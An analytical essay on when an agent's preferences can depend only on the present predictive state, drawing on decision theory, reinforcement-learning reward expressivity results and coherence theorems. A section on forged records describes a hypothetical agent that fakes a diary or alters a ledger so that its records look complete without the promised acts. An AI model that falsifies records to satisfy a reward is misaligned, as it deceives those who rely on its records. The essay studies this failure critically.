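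Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in front of an agent, writes the result on a board, takes the coin away and later wipes the board. The agent can look at the board, serve tea or wait. Serving tea is worth 1 to the agent if the coin fell heads and −1 if it fell tails, and not serving is worth 0. Nobody else saw the toss, and the guests react to the tea in the same way however the coin fell.

Before the board is wiped, an agent that looks at it sees "heads" after one history and "tails" after the other, so the two histories belong to different predictive states and the preference is Markov. After the wiping, the probabilities of future observations are the same for both histories, so they belong to one predictive state. Serving tea in that state is worth 1 after heads and −1 after tails, which makes the preference history-dependent. An agent that acts only on the predictive state averages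 at most 0, while an agent that remembers the toss serves tea only after heads and averages 1/2.

Now suppose the wiping was careless, and the test "shine a torch at a slant and see a stroke of chalk" has probability 0.1 if the coin fell heads and 0 if it fell tails. There are then two predictive states again, so the preference is Markov. The agent only has to be able to use the torch, not actually use it. A much fainter trace would also be enough, unless we ignore small differences in probability. If someone then washes the board properly, the same preference becomes history-dependent.

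The agent's own memory doesn't count as a record, because predictive states cover only what the environment will show. A preference about a result that only the agent remembers is therefore history-dependent. If the agent wrote the result in a notebook that it can open again, the notebook would be part of the environment and the preference would be Markov.

Whether any past event is completely inert depends on how finely we describe the present. As far as physicists know, the fundamental laws are reversible, so the exact present state of every particle determines the past as well as the future. In the exchange about a logbook that records every event, Byrnes accepted that this lets us recast any preference about conduct as a preference about the state of the world at a later date. A wish never to use one's little finger becomes a condition on the speeds of individual air molecules on 1 January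 2050, far too long for anyone to write down. Byrnes thought this an irrelevant technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, many different pasts lead to the same present. The complete physical present may well determine the whole past, which would leave no inert events or history-dependent preferences, but there are plenty of both at any level of detail an agent could use.

### Two ways of caring about the past

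Some preferences about the past need no memory, even after every record has gone. Let q be 1 if someone asked the coffee robot for a cup earlier and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the robot brings a cup now and 0 otherwise. Making a cup costs 0.1. Suppose first that the robot likes requests and likes deliveries, and simply adds them up:

U = q + c − 0.1c

Bringing a cup adds 0.9 whether or not anyone asked. The robot collected its 1 for the request when the request came, and it can then forget about it. The robot from the original example wants to bring coffee only to someone who asked, so its utility multiplies the two events:

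U = qc − 0.1c

Here the past event changes the value of a present one, so the robot has to remember it.

The same distinction applies to any history h, the state s it leads to, and a plan f for the future. The past and the future are merely summed if

U(h, f) = A(h) + B(s, f)

The term A(h) is the same for every plan the agent could now choose, so it has no effect on the choice. The past and the future interact if the second term also depends on something m(h) that the state leaves out:

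U(h, f) = A(h) + B(s, m(h), f)

An event becoming inert matters only for preferences of this interacting kind. Someone who is glad that the coin fell heads has a summed preference, so wiping the board doesn't change what they should do.

An agent that maximizes its expected total reward can ignore what it has already earned, but a cautious agent may not be able to. Suppose an agent maximizes the expected square root of its total. With nothing earned so far, it prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 9 or nothing, because √4 = 2 and ½√9 = 1.5. With 100 already earned, it prefers the gamble, because the expected square root is about 10.22 with the gamble and 10.20 with the sure 4. This agent has to remember its total, even though each reward was Markov.

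### No experiment can tell the difference

Someone who takes Kosoy's view of the three-state example could call interacting preferences about inert events idle, because no experiment could reveal the difference they depend on. Two people who remember the toss differently have no way to settle whether to serve tea. Some of these preferences are also ones few people would defend, such as wanting to sit through a bad play because the ticket was expensive.

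An event that no longer affects the environment can still affect what the agent does. Anyone who saw the toss can use it to predict the agent's tea. Baltieri and colleagues' joint process, which predicts actions and observations together, would therefore distinguish heads from tails, although the predictive state merges them.

An agent can discover an interacting preference by experiment if it receives the rewards. Gaon and Brafman study agents that don't know the rule behind a history-dependent reward. Their algorithms store the sequences of events that led to a reward and those that didn't, then infer a finite automaton that separates the two. The automaton's current state becomes part of the agent's state. Gaon and Brafman prove that one version converges to the best policy if a finite automaton can express the rule, the agent keeps trying every action, and the underlying learning method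 converges. The claim that no experiment could help is therefore true only when the agent receives no reward signal.

In everyday life, people care about promises, guilt and the origin of a painting, but these usually leave traces, because the other party remembers, a witness turns up or a laboratory can date the canvas. To see whether people care about the past itself, we have to remove the traces. Suppose someone made a promise to a dying friend without witnesses. Or suppose a judge saw a theft, but a fire has destroyed the evidence against the thief. Or suppose a collector watched a dealer swap an original for a copy that no test could distinguish from it. Most people in these positions would still think the past event gave them some reason to act differently.

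The environment-first view is compatible with this. It classifies such preferences as history-dependent, which seems right, but showing that an agent should give them up requires a separate argument.

### The mother's coin

One such argument is that these preferences lead people to undo their own plans. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) traces the standard example to Peter Diamond's 1967 work and Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it but strictly prefers to decide by tossing a coin.

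Suppose she tosses the coin alone and puts it back in her pocket. The predictive state is the same before the toss, after heads and after tails, with two hopeful children, a treat and a coin. If tossing was best in that state before, it is still best now. So she keeps tossing, and neither child ever gets the treat.

She could pick a child at random without any coin. But if her utility depends only on who gets the treat, a random choice is worth the average of two equally good outcomes, so it can't be better than choosing one child outright. Her preference for choosing at random violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that the value of one branch of a lottery not depend on the other branches.

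In Fudenberg and Levine's example of this dependence, someone weakly prefers 8 for themselves and 5 for a stranger to an equal split of 7 each. If a coin flip decides whether they face this choice, and the other outcome gives them 1,000 and the stranger nothing, the same person may prefer the equal split because the stranger has already faced an unfair risk. Once the choice arises, the 1,000 is no longer possible, but it still affects which split they prefer.

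In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson examine the assumption behind the difficulty, which decision theorists call consequentialism. It says that a choice at any moment should depend only on what could happen later. An agent that acts only on predictive states obeys a version of it. Bradley and Stefánsson explain why the mother shouldn't toss again. If heads favours her daughter and she repeats the toss whenever the first one lands heads, her daughter's overall chance falls to a quarter and her son's rises to three quarters. They also cite a compatible explanation that likewise relies on the first toss, namely that the treat already belongs to the daughter after heads.

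In their harder example, a decision maker can give a good worth 1 to one person, or toss a coin between two others, in which case the winner gets slightly less, say 0.95. After the toss, a decision maker who looks only ahead would give the good to the first person, and if they foresee this they have no reason to toss. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the winner should still get it, because having a real chance benefited both people in the toss and breaking the plan would destroy that benefit.

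They add that a modeller can avoid the conflict with consequentialism by describing each outcome so that it includes the chances each person had. This satisfies the assumption formally, though perhaps not in spirit. It is again state augmentation, applied to outcomes instead of states.

Jaffray (2013) points out in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that if we abandon consequentialism and let a choice depend on more than the part of the decision tree still ahead, Bellman's principle fails, and so does the usual way of planning backwards from the end. The mother needs to remember only whether she has tossed the coin and, if so, how it fell. With those three possibilities in the state, she can use the Bellman equation again. A preference that depended on every chance the children had ever had would need much more memory.

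Even without that memory in the state, she can stick to her plan, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) credit the idea to Machina and argue that it makes a preference for fair procedures dynamically consistent, even if nothing forces people to keep to their plans. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) also casts doubt on the claim that such preferences are self-defeating. If a person values a fair chance for its own sake, that value is one of their standards, and it is left out of the usual complaint that people with these preferences end up badly off by their own standards. I don't think the argument about undoing plans shows that the mother is irrational, provided she remembers the toss.

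### Two time preferences in one agent

The mother's preference is directly about a past event, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that memory can be necessary even when every goal an agent starts with is Markov. In the example, the agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 now, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 now, with a discount factor of 0.9. The environment has a single state, so the agent's past choices don't change any prediction.

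The agent values each course of action by adding the two discounted totals:

| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the next day the agent is in the same state with the same choice, so if it makes a new plan, it plays again. It then always plays, which is the worst course in the table. An agent that must make the same choice whenever it is in the same state does best by always working, which is worth 3.00.

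Pitis proves that the problem is general. The proof requires each goal and the combined preference to satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency means that today's ranking of tomorrow's actions matches tomorrow's ranking. The combined preference must also be indifferent whenever every goal is, give each goal some weight, and work for any set of goals. These requirements concern consistency and include no principle of fairness between the goals.

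Suppose a household robot serves Alice and Bob, who discount the future at different rates. When Bob is indifferent between two plans and Alice is not, the robot's preference can come only from Alice, so it has to discount at her rate. When only Bob has a preference, it has to discount at his. No Markov reward on the original states can do both, but one could if Alice and Bob discounted at the same rate.

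The repair adds a weight for each goal to the state. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by its goal's discount factor and divides by the discount factor of the combined preference. If the combined factor is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 5/9 of its previous value at each step. Play is worth 0.5 at the first step, 0.28 at the second and 0.15 at the third, while work is always worth 0.3, so the agent plays once and then works.

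Because the discount factors are constant in this example, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed. A counter on the wall showing the number of steps would make the combined preference Markov. If the discount factors varied with the agent's actions, the weights would depend on its past actions.

A supporter of predictive states can question the premises. Pitis notes that an objectively correct discount rate, if there were one, would remove the impossibility. Pitis also doubts that dynamic consistency suits long plans, since it binds all later decision makers to the first one's preferences. A compromise that Pitis calls historical discounting lets the influence of earlier preferences fade, though the agent still has to remember the past for a while. In one variant, the agent's tastes shift during the first ten steps towards playing occasionally. With slow fading, the agent plays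 once, works for 23 steps and then plays every tenth step. This plan is worth 3.163 to the first decision maker, compared with 3.200 for a plan that fully follows its preferences.

### Forged records

An agent that values only the predictive state has to value two pasts equally whenever no future observation could tell them apart. Suppose the agent promised a dying friend to keep a minute's silence every day for a year and to note each one in a diary, which is the only trace the silences leave. If it wants the diary to be complete, it could skip every silence and write all the entries on the last evening. A perfect forgery leads to the same predictive state as a true diary, so the agent has no reason to prefer keeping the promise, and it will prefer the forgery if each silence takes some effort.

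Byrnes made the same point about the logbook. An agent that cares only about what a ledger contains in 2050 can do whatever it likes for 25 years, then break into the ledger and change it.

Forgery also changes the wiped-board example, where the faint trace made the preference for tea Markov only because nobody could fake it. Suppose the agent has chalk that can reproduce the trace exactly, and using it subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. A history with heads and a real trace now leads to the same predictive state as a history with tails and a forged one, so the original preference is history-dependent again, although the trace is as durable as before. The closest Markov substitute is a preference for serving tea if the trace is there. After tails, an agent with this preference forges the trace and serves tea, for a total reward of 0.9. An agent that cares about the coin does neither,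 because forging the trace would subtract 0.1 from its reward and serving tea would subtract another 1.

If a laboratory could detect the forgery even one time in a thousand, the two pasts would again lead to different predictive states. Whether a promise-keeper's preference is Markov would then depend on how skilled forgers are compared with examiners, which has nothing to do with what the promise-keeper wants.

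A supporter of predictive states can answer that an agent which forged the diary and then forgot doing so is in the same position as one that kept its promise, since neither can find out whether it kept the promise. But the agent decides whether to forge the diary while it still knows the truth, and a preference for really keeping the promise can guide that decision without any experiment.

A Markov preference can also give some protection, because it may depend on the current action as well as the state. A penalty for forging, applied at the moment of forging, is a summed preference and needs no memory. The same is true of a reward for each silence, given as the agent keeps it. An agent with these rewards doesn't care how convincing the diary is. However, without a memory or record of whether it made the promise, it would keep the silences even if it hadn't, and someone could forge the record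 too. The penalty also covers only the acts its designer listed, so an agent that still wants a complete diary could avoid it by persuading someone else to write the entries.

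## What behaviour the restriction rules out

An agent whose reward depends only on the predictive state has no reason to prefer a true diary to a perfect forgery. Suppose we settle the earlier questions by fixing the agent's interface, leaving rewards out of the observations and requiring predictions to match exactly. Every history h then has one predictive state σ(h). The agent's preferences are Markov on this state if they can be expressed as a reward r(z, a), where z is the predictive state and a is the current action.

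### Equal values for equivalent histories

Suppose the agent has n steps left, and let V_n(h) be the highest expected total it can get after history h:

V_n(h) = max_a [ r(σ(h), a) + γ Σ_o ρ(o | h, a) V_{n−1}(hao) ]

Two histories h and h′ with the same predictive state both have the value 0 when no steps are left. Assume that any two such histories have equal values with n − 1 steps left. The first term in the brackets is the same for h and h′, because the reward depends only on the state and the action. The probabilities ρ are the same, because histories in one predictive state give the same predictions. The longer histories hao and h′ao also share a predictive state, so they have the same value by assumption. Each action is therefore worth the same after h as after h′, so V_n(h) = V_n(h′), and by induction this holds for every n. If rewards are bounded, the steps beyond the nth add an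 amount that shrinks to zero as n grows, so the result also holds for an agent that never stops.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* contains a more general version of this result. It covers any information state, meaning a state that predicts both rewards and its own next value. Predictive states predict their own next value by construction, but this doesn't guarantee that they also determine the reward. Assuming that the agent's preferences are Markov means assuming that they do.

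Under the restriction, if histories h and h′ lead to the same state, a policy that takes action a after h and a different action b after h′ is optimal only if a and b tie for best in that state. Both histories must be able to occur under the policy, because a choice the agent never faces doesn't affect how well the policy does. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two policies that differ only in a state neither of them reaches, so no reward can make one better than the other when measured from the start state.

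If the agent that served tea only after heads has Markov preferences, serving tea and waiting must be equally good once the board is clean, so the agent would do just as well to serve tea every time or never. Someone who sees it reliably serve tea only after heads can conclude that it is indifferent between serving tea and waiting or has a history-dependent preference.

When several policies are optimal for a Markov reward, any policy that combines their actions state by state is optimal too. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal ones for a Markov reward only if each state has a list of acceptable actions and the set contains every policy that chooses from those lists. The task "always go in the same direction" fails this test when the state is a position on a grid. If always going north and always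 going east are both optimal, so is going north from some squares and east from others. Markov rewards also can't make it strictly best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if that is optimal, so is always playing rock.

Whether the reward for the first task is Markov depends on the environment. If the agent walks through snow and can see its footprints, the predictive state includes the direction it came from, so a reward for keeping to that direction is Markov. If fresh snow covers the footprints, the same reward is history-dependent.

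Abel and colleagues show that such failures are common. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to find a suitable Markov reward for each set or establish that none exists. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no such reward.

### A reward for every habit

These results rule out some sets of policies, and single policies that use information the state omits. A single policy that uses only the state can always be made optimal. For any such policy π, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defines a reward of +1 for taking the action π(z) in state z and −1 for taking any other. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the policy earns 10 in total, while departing from it once at the start earns 8. Any policy that behaves differently earns less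 than π.

In this version, as in the cliff example, an agent might disobey once to keep collecting rewards for longer. Skalse and Abate avoid this by using rewards of 0 and −1 instead. Following the policy then earns a total of 0, the highest possible, however long the process lasts.

Both rewards are Shah's construction with states in place of histories. A robot that only twitches passes the test in every environment, because always taking the same action requires no information. The restriction therefore doesn't require behaviour to be sensible or directed at a goal. It excludes only behaviour that depends on information missing from the predictive state, and how much is missing varies between environments.

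### Two rooms and a clock

Suppose an agent starts in room A and can stay or switch to room B. It always sees which room it is in and has the same two actions in both. There are two predictive states, one for each room.

Over ten steps the agent can make 1,024 different sequences of moves. Only three come from a policy that depends on the room alone: staying in A throughout, switching once and then staying in B, and switching every time. A patrol that spends two steps in each room isn't among them, because the agent stays after its first step in A and switches after its second, although both histories end in A. The patrol is optimal only if staying and switching are equally good.

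Always switching is a function of the room, so a reward of 1 for each switch makes it strictly optimal. But suppose we want to exclude habits of this kind and allow rewards only for being in a room, x for A and y for B. Starting from A, the possible totals are:

- stay in A: x / (1 − γ)
- switch once, then stay: x + γy / (1 − γ)
- always switch: (x + γy) / (1 − γ²)

The third total is always a weighted average of the other two, with weights γ/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 + γ). With x = 1, y = 0 and γ = 0.9, the three totals are 10, 1 and about 5.26. The average is less than the larger of the other two totals unless they are equal, which requires x = y. Always switching is therefore optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which room it is in.

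*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about two states in an environment where rewards depend only on the state. That environment also has another pair of states, where the agent can stay in the first but must return to it immediately from the second. If the second has the higher reward, alternating is strictly best, because it is the only way to keep collecting that reward. So what a room-only reward rules out depends on the agent's other options as well as on its state.

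Now suppose a sign on the wall alternates between "even" and "odd" at each step. The current sign determines the next one, so there are four predictive states, one for each combination of room and sign. Let the reward be 1 for being in A when the sign shows "even" or in B when it shows "odd", and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts in A on an even step and always switches collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. If it stays put at the first step, it is in the wrong room at the next step and can collect at most 9.1. The behaviour that required indifference without the sign is now strictly optimal, even though the sign doesn't affect the rooms or the doors.

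The agent still doesn't behave exactly like one that enjoys switching. Suppose someone holds the door shut for one step, so that it is in A on an odd step. The reward now favours staying in A for another step, which puts it back in time with the sign. An agent with a reward for switching would leave at once. Abel and colleagues judge policies by their value from a fixed starting state, and mention the stricter requirement that a policy be best from every state. The two standards give different verdicts here. For rewards that depend only on the predictive state and not on the action, always switching fares as follows:

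| What the agent sees besides the room | Predictive states | Can be strictly best from the start? | Can be strictly best from every state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | No | No |
| A sign showing "even" or "odd" | 4 | Yes | No |
| A counter of the steps so far | Infinitely many | Yes | No |
| A lamp that is lit if the last move was a switch | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent log of every move | One for each history | Yes | Yes |

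The counter doesn't help in the last column because, at the same moment, an agent in A would have to prefer B for the next step and an agent in B would have to prefer A. The lamp removes this conflict with a single bit, since the agent can prefer the lamp to be lit. Which events the environment records matters more than how many states it has.

With the log, the restriction rules out no behaviour, because no two histories share a predictive state. Any policy, including the two-step patrol, is strictly best from every state if the reward is −1 whenever the latest entry departs from that policy and 0 otherwise. If someone removes the log, 1,021 of the 1,024 sequences again require a tie, even when the reward may depend on the action. The agent's body, its abilities and what it wants could be the same in both cases.

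### When only the final state counts

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gets more out of a stricter rule. The agent sees the whole state, chance plays no part, and the agent cares only about the state at a final time T. There are no rewards along the way. The value of a state at an earlier time is the best final value the agent can still reach from it:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over all states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step

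An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Suppose the agent can move to either X or Y from two different states, and at the same time step the policy moves to X from one and to Y from the other. The first choice requires V(X, t) ≥ V(Y, t), and the second requires the reverse, so the two values are equal. The final states the policy reaches from X and from Y must then have equal values too. If equalities like this link all the final states in a chain, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values every final state the same. Wentworth and Lorell prove that every other policy is optimal for some agent that does not value all final states equally.

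In the two rooms, an agent that always switches will move at the last step from A to B, or from B to A. Both moves can be optimal only if ending in A is as good as ending in B. Adding a clock doesn't change this, because the theorem already lets the policy depend on the time. If the policy is only within ε of optimal, the values of ending in A and in B can differ by at most ε.

The theorem rules out behaviour in large part because it assumes no rewards along the way. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if rewards at earlier steps are unrestricted, any policy is optimal for some choice of those rewards. The theorem is therefore more informative about an agent that works for many steps towards a distant goal than about one that is rewarded at every step. A supporter of predictive states would have to defend this assumption separately, because the choice of state doesn't determine when rewards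 count.

The choice of state also matters, because the proof relies on different routes leading to the same state. A reader commenting on the post asked whether later states could simply include a record of earlier ones. The reader imagined a building with a front door, a side door and two prize rooms, each reachable from either door. A policy that picks room A from the front and room B from the side is optimal only if the rooms are equally good. But if the states include the route, and routes that go straight are worth 3 more, the same policy is optimal, because "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states. More generally, Byrnes noted that if the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes ever meet, every route is the best way to reach the state where it ends, so the theorem rules out no policy.

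With predictive states, the two routes to room A end in the same state if nothing the agent could later observe would show which door it used, so the modeller doesn't have to decide whether they do. If there is a camera over the side door and the agent can look at the recording, the routes end in different states. Predictive states also remove one of the theorem's limitations. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state, but an agent that knows how its environment works can always calculate its predictive state from its history. Moves between predictive states involve chance, so the argument would have to compare expected values instead of certain ones.

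Another reader of the post accepted that a utility-maximiser from the restricted class might well be dangerous, but asked why we should expect a superintelligent machine to come from that class. Changing the definition of state doesn't answer this. We can use predictive states to work out which preferences are in the class, but we would still need evidence about which preferences machines have.

### Are world-states coarse enough?

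Shah raised a related doubt when a reader suggested that we should expect an AI to have a utility function over world-states instead of histories. Shah replied that this expectation relies on intuition, not mathematics, and probably wouldn't rescue the argument anyway, unless the world-states are very coarse and include only the features humans care about.

Predictive states are coarser than a full physical description and don't depend on what humans care about, but they merge only differences that the agent could never detect. People ignore many differences that are easy to detect. Ngo's traveller, for example, can check their bank balance after the round trip and find it $150 lower, so the trip ends in a new predictive state. The traveller's preference for round trips can therefore be a preference about predictive states, and the behaviour shows no inconsistency.

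Shah's doubt therefore still applies in any environment with plenty of clocks, receipts and cameras. There, the restriction excludes only behaviour that depends on events that left no trace, such as keeping a promise to a dying friend that nobody else heard. This is awkward for anyone who hoped the restriction would separate purposeful agents from the rest, because it allows the twitching robot but rules out the person who keeps the promise, unless that person is indifferent between keeping it and breaking it.

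The restriction also rules out some sensible behaviour. Suppose an agent must divide ten identical items between two people, one at a time, and wants the person who ends up with fewer to have as many as possible. Giving the next item to whoever has fewer leaves each with 5. If the two people react alike however many items they have, and nothing shows the totals, the predictive state never changes. An agent that must act on that state alone can do no better than toss a coin each time, which leaves the worse-off person with about 3.8 items on average. Skalse and Abate describe a similar choice between two kinds of reward, where the best action can depend on how much of each the agent has already collected. The preference would become Markov if the environment included a scoreboard showing both totals.

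### An axiom about ignoring the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat the restriction as an axiom of rationality, which they call memorylessness. Let τ be a course of events that ends in state s, and let L and M be two lotteries over what happens from s onwards. Write τ·L for τ followed by L. The axiom requires that

τ·L is at least as good as τ·M if and only if L is at least as good as M

The past may affect how well things have gone overall, but it can't change which future is better. With the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, this implies that utility has the form

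u(tτ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

where t is a single transition, τ is now whatever follows it, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. The multiplier plays the same role as the variable discount of Bowling and colleagues, but it can be greater than 1. Provided that the total utilities converge, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by analogy with prediction. They find it reasonable that a present state containing all the information needed to predict the future should also contain all the information needed to compare possible futures. This doesn't follow, because once the board is clean, the result of the toss no longer predicts anything but still determines whether tea is the better choice.

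What the axiom rules out also depends on how the state is defined. If the state is only the room, the agent that patrols two rooms and strictly prefers to spend two steps in each violates the axiom, because in A it prefers to stay if it has just arrived and to switch if it has already stayed once. If the state also includes the "even" or "odd" sign on the wall, the patrol stays on even steps and switches on odd ones, so the same preference can satisfy the axiom. If it includes a permanent log, only one complete history leads to each state, and the axiom no longer restricts how the agent ranks plans from the start. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when a goal doesn't fit the axiom.

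Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider a stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, under which only the first and last states matter. The utility of a course of events is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a number to each state, s is the first state and s′ is the last. A course of events that ends in the state where it began is therefore worth the same as not moving. They say that the axiom suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not diving or figure skating, where the performance matters.

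A diver who wants a high score in a competition has a path-oblivious preference, because the score on the board is part of the final state. The preference to have dived well is not path-oblivious unless the score or some other lasting record always reflects how good the dive was. If judges make mistakes, a diver who cares only about the score would rather have a poor dive with a high score than a good dive with a low one.
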